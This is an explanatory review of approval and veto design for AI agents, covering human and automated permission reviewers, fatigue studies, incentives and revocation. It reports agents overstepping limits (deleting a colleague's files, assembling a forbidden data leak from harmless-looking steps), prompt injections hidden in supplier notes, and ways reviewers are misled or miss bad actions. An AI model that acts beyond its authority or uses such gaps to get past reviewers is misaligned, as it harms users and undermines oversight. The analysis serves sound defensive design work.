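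Not every party has to be a person answering prompts. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that checks each action against the agent's spending limits and access rights, the owner's written rules, and the website's statement of what the action would change and whether it could be reversed. It combines the three judgements cautiously and signs a record of the result. Unlike most other schemes, this gives the service owner a formal part in the decision.

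IMDA adds a sensible rule of thumb that users should not be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. Under this rule, if an employee who cannot open the payroll approved the third request in the table, the agent would gain no authority.

The overlap also has to be reassessed as the task proceeds. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that reading a record, sending it to an outside service for processing, and sharing the resulting draft require separate decisions. For example, an agent with permission to read the invoices would need separate permission to email them to an accountant.

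The overlap rule protects people well when one party is careless, but it requires every party to consider every request. A certifier, for example, has no useful opinion on whether a particular company needs a reporting add-on.

### One decider for each kind of request

Allocation by kind sends each request to the party best placed to judge it.

| Kind of request | Who decides | An example for a billing agent |
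|---|---|---|
| The user's personal data and money | End user | Reading the employee's private calendar to schedule a payment reminder |
| The organisation's systems, data and budget | Operator | Reading invoices, and for how long |
| Actions that would be wrong almost everywhere | Model developer | Sending login details to a stranger |
| Classes of action that endanger outsiders | Independent party | Cutting off customers who have not paid |

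The developer and the independent party would mostly decide in advance, by setting ceilings and issuing certificates, so only the user and the operator would regularly see individual requests.

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, already divides approval in a simple way for its own IT tickets. According to IMDA, it scored every type of ticket on how much damage a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent may not touch the last 10%, which includes changes to security and permissions. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates,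 so the example shows that a company can run such a scheme without showing whether it prevents mistakes.

Surapani and colleagues suggest a shorter list. Messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and releases to live systems would need fresh approval from the owner, while low-risk reading would only need to be logged. This is a good starting list for a company without time to score every task.

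Many requests belong to more than one kind. A reporting add-on might cost money and also copy customers' invoices to another firm. The budget holder should decide on the payment, whoever is responsible for customer data should decide on the copying, and either should be able to stop the purchase. Dividing the veto by kind therefore still needs the overlap rule, but only among the people whose money, data or systems the request would affect.

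### Who classifies the request

If the kind of request determines who can veto it, whoever labels a request also chooses who decides it. The agent should not label its own requests, because an agent trying to finish a task would have a reason to pick the label that leads to the fastest approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators should determine when an action needs human approval, and the same reasoning applies to whose approval it needs.

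Labels can mislead even when nobody is trying to cheat. Dayos lets its agent handle "access requests" without an engineer but bars it from "permission modifications." A request for billing access could fit either description. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes defining grants by their effects within a task rather than by the tools involved. An administrative role would then count as a permission change, whatever label the ticket carried.

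Operators have their own reasons to mislabel requests, since filing a risky one under "our systems" could keep an outsider from seeing it. The developer or certifier should therefore publish default categories, and operators should be allowed to move a request only into a stricter category. If two categories seem equally plausible, the stricter one should apply.

### Disagreement, silence and emergencies

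The overlap rule settles disagreements automatically, because one refusal is enough. When the veto is divided by kind of request, people are more likely to argue about whose decision it is. Finance might claim authority over invoices because they are financial records, while the privacy officer might claim it because they contain customers' names and addresses. Besanson would settle such conflicts with rules of precedence written beforehand, or send them to a person. Besanson thinks agents should not negotiate the answer in ordinary language, because nobody could audit the result.

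Sending the dispute upwards works inside one company, because it has a boss, but may not work between companies. *MPAC* (2026) notes that if Alice's agent and Bob's agent disagree, and neither person has authority over the other's agent, no single person can decide. Unless a contract specifies who prevails, the action should not go ahead.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable or when the agent attempts something no approval policy covers. The agent can still do some work while it waits. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) describes a "delegation envelope" within which the agent can act freely, but it must ask before going beyond it. While waiting, the agent could draft a message without sending it, or place a hold on an airline fare without buying the ticket.

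Emergencies are harder because refusing a request can itself cause damage. Suppose criminals start encrypting a company's files at three in the morning, and a security agent asks to disconnect the affected machines. Waiting for four approvers would give the criminals time to encrypt more files. Besanson allows for any-of authority here, meaning that any one qualified person can approve the request, as any senior clinician can authorise an exception in a hospital. The organisation must declare this arrangement in advance and say who qualifies.

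The emergency power should also be narrow. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, an agent may isolate a machine but not delete its data, which is about the right boundary for the security agent too. The grant should last hours, and the usual deciders should review it the next day. Neither the agent nor the emergency approver should be able to lift a ceiling by declaring an emergency. But any party with a veto should be able to stop an agent without the others' agreement.

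### Expiry, revocation and appeal

A grant of authority should end when the reason for it ends. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong whose practice IMDA describes, the human resources director authorises a payroll agent separately for each monthly run, so anyone who hijacks the agent this month cannot use last month's approval. Each authorisation names the employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer.

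Some grants have to end before they expire. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that a human owner issues to one particular agent. It expires at a set time, but the owner can revoke it earlier if the agent misbehaves. Where several parties had to approve a grant, any of them should be able to withdraw it, since otherwise each would lose its veto once it approved. The withdrawal must also apply to any agents further down the chain of delegation. Besanson's design does this by recalculating the overlap at each step, so that revoking authority at one level removes it from every level below. *Access Control for Agentic AI* adds that agents working on the same job should draw on a single allowance. Otherwise an agent with $100 to spend could create five helpers with $100 each.

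Authority can be revoked in part. Under *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent that places orders by itself could lose that power when the evidence for its reliability weakens, but keep the authority to analyse and recommend. Partial revocation is less disruptive, so people will probably use it earlier. Everyone who approved the original grant should have to approve again before the lost authority is restored.

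The literature covers appeals much less. A workable rule would let the person who gave the task appeal, but not the agent, which could otherwise wear people down with repeated requests. Someone other than the original decision-maker should hear the appeal, and the agent should keep its existing authority in the meantime. IMDA suggests that organisations can require a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action, which would give the person appealing specific reasons to answer. Many appeals would be unnecessary if refusals came with a narrower option. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends that approval prompts show the less intrusive alternative, and refusals could do the same. For example, a refusal to grant the administrator's role could offer a role that only reads invoices.

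### More refusals of harmless requests

The overlap rule increases mistaken refusals. Suppose each of four parties wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are unrelated. All four would approve only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of harmless requests, so the agent would lose almost one in five. If the parties tend to make the same mistakes, the loss is smaller, but the extra approvers catch fewer bad requests.

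This is a serious objection to asking four people about every request. It applies less to fixed rules and accurate automated reviewers. Anthropic's two-stage classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own sample, and four reviewers with that error rate would together block at most 1.6%. Dividing the veto by kind of request avoids most of the problem because most requests go to only one party.

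### Approvers who rely on each other

A second approver should catch some of what the first one misses, but each may take less care because the other is there, which psychologists call social loafing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested for this with a task that simulated reading mammograms. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched images alone for rare targets, while 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other.

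In the first experiment, the second inspectors could not see what the first had marked. They showed no sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the marks and spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors did, but the pairs still found more targets than individuals. But in two aviation studies that Cymek reviews, pairs monitoring an autopilot detected no more failures than one person did.

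Hospitals have tried double-checking on a much larger scale, often requiring two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports on 298 nurses observed giving 5,140 doses to children. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Associations between double checking and medication administration errors* (2020), most nurses made the required double-checks but rarely independently, and checks that were not independent made little difference to errors. Errors were rarer and less serious where nurses double-checked without being required to, but those nurses may have been more careful anyway, since nobody assigned the checks at random.

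The wider evidence for double-checking is thin. The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found 13 studies. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double-checking to significantly fewer errors. An older study, cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one, but the researchers doubted that the difference mattered in practice.

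*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reasons why the second check works less well than hoped. Responsibility can shift between the two checkers, junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and busy wards skip the check when no second nurse is free. The paper recommends reserving independent checks for higher-risk cases.

Approvers of agents' requests should do likewise, and answer before they see each other's answers. Hiding the answers has a drawback, because Cymek's second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than the first inspectors when they could see the first inspectors' marks. The drawback is worth accepting for a deletion that nobody can reverse, but probably not for a calendar entry.

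The hospital evidence counts more heavily against the overlap rule than against dividing the veto by kind of request. Two nurses checking the same dose answer the same question, and earlier research cited by Cymek found more loafing when people's contributions duplicate each other. A budget holder and a privacy officer answer different questions, so neither can assume the other has done the work. *AuthorityLens* (2026) gives a banking example in which one participant can only request payments and another can only approve them. Neither can pay anyone alone, but either could if both had full access and only promised to check each other.

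*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that having one AI agent review another's action provides weaker security than using two people. This is a good reason to doubt the multi-agent approval that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend for moderate stakes, at least when the agents run on the same model.

### One person to answer for each decision

Even a well-designed division can leave nobody responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a payment that goes wrong after separate agents plan it, look up the details and carry it out, each with a narrow role and its own partial log. Investigators then struggle to identify which decision caused the error. Four human approvers could cause the same problem, since each could point out that the other three had also approved the request.

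The best reply is to divide the veto but keep responsibility for each approval undivided. Shavit and colleagues wanted at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that somebody always has a reason to prevent it. *AgenticOS* (2026) has more detailed requirements: a high-risk decision needs an identifiable person responsible for it, and the log should record who confirmed the action, what the confirmation covered and which version of the policy applied.

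PwC Singapore does something similar with a set of agents that draft internal reports. According to IMDA, one team advises on risk, another builds and monitors the system, and specialists approve the text. A "use case owner" is still accountable for responsible use and for making sure people oversee the agents properly.

Naming one person can also create a scapegoat, particularly if the company picks a junior employee who cannot realistically say no. So the person who answers for a grant must have the power to refuse it, the information to judge it and enough time to read it. When a request covers several kinds of authority, each decider would answer for one part, and the person who releases the combined grant would answer for checking that every part had been approved. That person could also refuse the request, but could not overrule another decider's refusal.

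## Who notices a bad request

An approver with the power to refuse and enough time to read can still approve something harmful. In 2026, several teams measured how often this happens by planting bad requests among ordinary ones and counting how many were approved. In the largest test, people did much worse than an automated reviewer. But automated reviewers also fail often when nobody has told them exactly what the agent may do.

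### Earlier permission prompts

Doubts about whether people pay attention to consent requests and warnings predate AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found that people accept a consent dialog more or less automatically when it looks like familiar small print. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that few Android users read or understood the list of permissions they saw when installing an app. A more encouraging 2013 study found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design.

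An agent's requests are harder to judge than an app's. Those Android apps listed their permissions once, at installation, whereas a coding agent may ask for permission a hundred times in a day. It often asks to run a command it has just written, and the user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task.

### People against an automated reviewer

Auto mode is Claude Code's automated reviewer. Before making it the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Each tester worked through a coding session and answered permission prompts. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

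People refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

The decline is clearly due to approval fatigue, but even early in a session, people missed about five in six dangerous commands. Shorter sessions would help, but people would still miss most of them.

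There are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human judgement. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. A developer guarding a real customer database might check more carefully. On the other hand, people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also built the reviewer that performed best, and it benefits if customers trust that reviewer. Finally, the experiment measured only missed dangers, so an approver who refused everything would have scored 100%. The result has to be read together with figures on false refusals, which come from other samples.

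Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

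Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because they see a danger, so the figures don't measure how much better people are at spotting risks in plans. But a plan comes when the user is already thinking about what they want, and it describes the whole task. An operator might make better use of a human approver by asking them to review the plan and the authority it requires, then having software check each action against what they approved.

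### Everyday requests and people outside the software industry

The testers were judging technical commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* put everyday requests to 113 people who did not work in software. Its scripted day had 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model approved eight actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people first wrote rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

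The first group stopped about 60% of the overreach, the second 54%, and the third, which had rules, only 40%. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically reliable. The table shows how often people approved each action when the agent asked.

| Action beyond the task | Asked about everything | Model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
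|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The rules themselves did little harm. The 35 people who wrote them faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these and their "allow" rules let 15 through. Most of the rules were "ask" rules, so the other 199 actions came back as questions, and people approved 133 of them. In all, 148 of the 245 actions went ahead. If people had approved 40% of the questions, as the first group did, about 95 actions would have gone ahead, almost the same rate as in the first group.

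The study was not designed to explain why people who had written rules approved so much. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the people still answering may have been the more permissive ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because more overreach went ahead in this group even after counting everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing the rules may also have made people feel that they had already taken precautions. People in all three groups felt very much in control, so an operator should not treat users' sense of control as evidence that they are protected.

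Not every approval in the table was a mistake. The study defined overreach by the day's stated goals, but some participants may have wanted the insurance, and users are entitled to approve extras they want. This explanation fits less well for reading private messages, which a third or more of every group approved when asked.

People in the first group stopped about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The first group judged everyday requests written in plain language, covering only 18 actions, more than a third of which were overreach. Each tester saw a single dangerous command, which was technical and sometimes came after dozens of harmless ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but their results fit the earlier argument for describing a request by its consequences. They also suggest that laboratory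 tests with many bad requests will make human approvers look better than they are at work, where bad requests are rare.

### What practitioners say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of those 107 said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third of the 107 also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the true figures are probably worse.

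The interviews help explain why. One practitioner complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent. Another stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. A third had three hours to deliver some work and read nothing. All three had the technical knowledge to judge a request, so training would not have made much difference, but fewer prompts or a later deadline might have.

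About 77% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This selective attention is sensible, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something different from what the interviewee expected.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks ordinary but does not show the code in the file that will run if the user approves.

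Experienced users may be changing how they supervise agents rather than giving up on supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. Someone who watches the work and steps in may catch things that a person clicking through prompts would miss. But an interruption can come too late, as it would for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

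Salerno and colleagues conclude that systems that learn from past approvals, such as the permission predictor described earlier, may learn the wrong thing from someone who is tired or in a hurry. If that person clicks "allow" fifty times in one afternoon, a system that treats those clicks as preferences would keep allowing similar requests from then on.

### When more prompts make an agent less safe

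If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about everything can be worse than asking about less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out in a simulation. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until reaching a set capacity, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

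A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would therefore fall to 50% after 50 reviews and to the minimum after 65. A program scores each action for risk and sends the riskier ones to this reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go through without review, and if it sends too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time a dangerous one arrives. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent.

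An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions when the program sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer. When the program sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the exact percentages mean little. Anthropic's experiment supports the curve's general shape, since people got worse as they saw more prompts. But the curve starts with reviewers catching every dangerous command, while fresh testers in the experiment caught only about 17%. Cutting the number of prompts would keep reviewers from getting worse, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

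Turan also had three AI reviewers stand in for people and label 125 actions. One was told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Human colleagues would surely disagree too, and one approver would accept some risks that another would call missed dangers. An operator who wants consistent decisions has to say, before requests arrive, how much risk is acceptable.

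### How automated reviewers fail

Auto mode's 89% was measured on clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far inside the company, the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 10% or 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so the test can't be used to compare the classifier with people. Anthropic advised that auto mode is better than having no checks but may be worse than carefully reviewing every action.

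OpenAI's figures for its own reviewer are similar. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases of overeager behaviour and approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from inside the company. They also found ways to mislead it into approving commands that the user had not authorised.

Reviewers have also been tested against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, planted attacks in recorded coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to improve its classifier. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and others that Anthropic had never seen. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attackers hid instructions in material the agent would read. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model under Auto-review.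 This difference reflects the models more than their reviewers. Without any reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks worked on the Claude models, compared with 19.03% on OpenAI's, so OpenAI's reviewer had the larger measurable effect.

Automated reviewers do much worse when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. Its auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier still missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the tasks to be ambiguous.

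In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why. They tested the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent. The three reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the forbidden actions. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

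In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approved. According to the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit. This was typical, since 132 of 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

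Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the agent's limits to each request, for example that it could delete only Alex's files from one project in the development area. They sent the same actions back to the same reviewers.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
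| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Reviewers approved fewer bad actions and also blocked fewer good ones, which is unusual because stricter reviewers normally block more good actions. The agents also behaved better, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 attempts when they repeated the tasks with the limits stated.

Using a stronger model did not make up for the missing rule. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at judging both risk and the user's intentions, but on these tasks a stronger OpenAI model approved 82 of 84 forbidden actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because the model declined to give a verdict in every case that reached the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. With this reviewer, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted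 actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

These results matter for who should hold the veto because the developer can supply a reviewer that applies a limit well, but somebody else has to set the limit. Only the user knew whose files they meant, and only the operator could have made a rule that nobody may delete a colleague's work. The billing case turned out well partly because the person asked for "read-only" access, which the reviewer could compare with the administrative role. If the person had asked only for "billing access", the reviewer might have approved the administrative role.

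The experiment took its statements of the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, but real users will leave things out. Even with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer often rated an action as poorly authorised and approved it anyway because the damage looked small or reversible, a policy its developer can change. Some reviewers also lacked the facts to apply the rule. For example, a command to cancel job 4187 does not show whose job it is. With the rules stated, reviewers that could not see the results of the agent's earlier searches missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% for those that could. Anthropic hides those results from its reviewer so that attackers cannot use them to plant instructions, but this also makes the reviewer more likely to miss forbidden actions.

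### Harmless steps that add up

An agent can also reach a forbidden result through steps that each look acceptable. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". A note from a supplier contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. To notice the problem, the approver would have to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

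The same thing can happen without an attacker. A billing agent might get permission to save invoices in a shared folder on Monday, and permission to open that folder to an outside accountant on Thursday. Each request is reasonable, but together they give the accountant access to everything else in the folder and to every invoice saved there later. Similarly, an agent with a limit of $100 per purchase can spend $900 by making ten purchases of $90.

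Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen would help. They divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of screen and had each person judge twelve requests, six of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
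| The action, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but not whether this broke the rules. Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The further improvement from arranging them, from 32.5% to 24.2%, could be chance in a study this small. For harmful requests that depended on a chain of steps, the two fullest screens did equally badly, with seven approvals out of 30 each.

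Better screens also made people take about twice as long and refuse more harmless requests. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, far more than in any workplace. Someone who sees one harmful request in a thousand is unlikely to spend 33 seconds on every request.

The program behind the last screen may be more useful than the screen. It records where each file came from, so anything built from the invoice rows counts as containing them. When Hossain and colleagues let the program block actions by itself, one agent's harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacks, while its completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100. The program needs a full record of what the agent did, and when parts were missing, it caught far fewer of the violations that built up over several steps.

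Dividing the veto by kind of request makes a bad request harder to notice. If the finance manager approves a payment and the privacy officer approves copying data, both may miss that the two approvals together send customer data to a new supplier. For a single request, the person who releases the combined grant can check for this. When requests are spread over a week, someone has to keep track of what the agent has already received, and normally only the operator can.

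### What a second approver adds

Even when neither approver relies on the other, a second one helps only with the cases that the first one missed:

joint miss rate = m₁ × m₂

Here m₁ is the first approver's miss rate, and m₂ is the second approver's miss rate on the cases the first one missed. The second approver's overall miss rate can be used for m₂ only if the two approvers make unrelated mistakes.

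Readers can check this because Anthropic reported how often one side in its experiment blocked a command that the other allowed. They can calculate the remaining numbers by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| The person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, so m₁ is 11.0%. People caught six of those 116, so m₂ is 110/116, or 94.8%, and the joint miss rate is 10.4%. Together the two would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, instead of six. The most likely explanation is that commands that look harmless to the software tend to look harmless to people too.

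Adding auto mode to a human approver stops 800 more commands than the person would stop alone, while adding a person to auto mode stops six more. This is a strong argument for giving every human approver an automated reviewer, but a weak one for adding a person to auto mode.

A second approver also adds mistaken refusals. If f₁ is the share of harmless requests the first approver refuses, and f₂ is the share the second refuses among those the first allowed, then:

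combined false refusals = f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂

Anthropic's classifier wrongly refused 0.4% of harmless actions (f₁). Claude Code users reject 3% of prompts, and if all those rejections were mistakes, the combined rate would be about 3.4%. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, adding a person would stop about six more dangerous actions over a million actions, but it would also cause up to 30,000 more refusals of harmless actions and require a very large number of prompts.

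Nobody should run a human check that way. A person who reviewed only the few irreversible requests would have more time for each and might do better than Anthropic's testers, though no experiment has shown this. The second approver should also know something the first does not. A colleague who owned the files would have noticed the deletion that the reviewer approved, even without being more attentive. A fixed rule against administrative roles is useful for the same reason, since it applies however harmless a request looks.

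### Approvers nobody has tested

These experiments tested users, hired testers, volunteers or software, but none tested a company's trained approvers, such as a head of payroll who sees five requests a week and knows what the records contain. The operator's claim to competence depends largely on such people. They have better information and see fewer prompts, and both seem to help, so they should do better than 13.6%, though we can only guess by how much.

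Subject expertise alone may not be enough to notice a bad request. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised, and only 8.6% noticed. Subject experts did worse than others in some scenarios. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes matching reviewers to the subject, sharing long tasks between shifts, rotating people between jobs, and excluding anyone who would benefit from approval. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody has measured how many more bad requests they would stop.

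There is even less evidence on independent parties. A certifier mostly sets limits on an agent's authority in advance, so planting bad requests in a queue would not test it. A fair test would give several certifiers the same agent with known faults and compare the limits they set. Insurers could eventually compare losses on certified and uncertified agents, but they would have to account for careful companies being more likely to seek a certificate.

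Operators can test their own approvers without waiting for researchers. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a prompt would work in an ordinary approval queue, with no risk to real systems. A company whose approvers handle 50 requests a week could plant one false request among them each week. After a year it would have about 50 results, enough to distinguish an approver who catches most bad requests from one who catches one in seven.

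## Who gains from a yes and who pays for a mistake

An approver who notices a bad request may still have reasons to approve it. Someone with an hour left before a deadline gains a lot from saying yes, and may lose little if the agent then damages another department's system.

The table compares what each party could gain and lose. Employees have their own row because a company's interests can differ from those of the person answering the agent's requests.

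| Approver | What a yes brings | What a bad yes costs | What a needless no costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user at home | A finished task | Their own money, data or safety | Time and annoyance |
| Employee | A finished task and a pleased manager | Blame, but seldom the loss itself | A missed deadline |
| Operator | Faster work and lower wage costs | Damaged systems and customers' claims | Slower work |
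| Model developer | More use of its models | Reputation and some legal claims | Customers who move to a rival |
| Independent party | Little, unless its fees depend on approvals | Reputation | Almost nothing |
| Service owner | Business from the agent's user | Misused accounts and complaints | A lost sale |

A needless refusal does immediate harm, and the person who asked will complain about it. A bad approval often does no harm, because many risky permissions never cause an accident. When one does, the harm may come months later and fall on someone other than the approver. Most approvers therefore have reason to approve too much. An independent party tends to refuse too much, unless it depends on fees from the companies it assesses.

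Home users' incentives are the best balanced, because they benefit from the finished task and bear much of the loss from a mistake. Even so, they grant agents a lot of authority when each extra permission saves them a few seconds.

### How users loosen their own permissions

The best data come from Claude Code, where 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands by June 2026. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a rule removed most of the protection.

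A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts off, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. This can be reasonable, because each prompt takes attention, few commands do damage, and on a work project the employer usually owns the files. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, constant prompts were leading engineers to bypass the checks entirely, so the company adopted auto mode.

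Companies also gain from fewer interruptions. Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more proposed code changes. Anthropic does not say whether it adjusted for differences between teams, and early adopters may have been faster anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the quality of the changes. Still, even a much smaller gain would be hard to resist, because managers see the extra output every week and may never see a serious accident.

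Anthropic gains from the extra work too, but a widely reported accident could drive customers away. In August 2026 it stopped charging users on four of its plans for the extra computing that the automated reviewer needs, which removed a small reason to switch the reviewer off.

### Why permissions grow and rarely shrink

In most of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues examined, users can widen an agent's limits during a session more easily than they can narrow them, a pattern the researchers call "expand-only". They name only two systems that support narrowing, the coding tool Cursor (through its administrator policy) and the agent platform OpenClaw. According to their appendix, people can also narrow permissions by editing Claude Code's settings, so the count depends on what qualifies as support for narrowing. Because they worked from public documentation, they may have missed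 some features.

Even when users can narrow an agent's permissions, they rarely do. Wang and colleagues also found no system that showed users how far an agent's permissions had grown over a session.

Incentives favor widening an agent's permissions over removing them. Widening a permission lets a blocked task continue. Nobody notices a benefit when someone removes a permission the agent hasn't used recently, but that person gets the complaint if something breaks, so few people will volunteer to do it.

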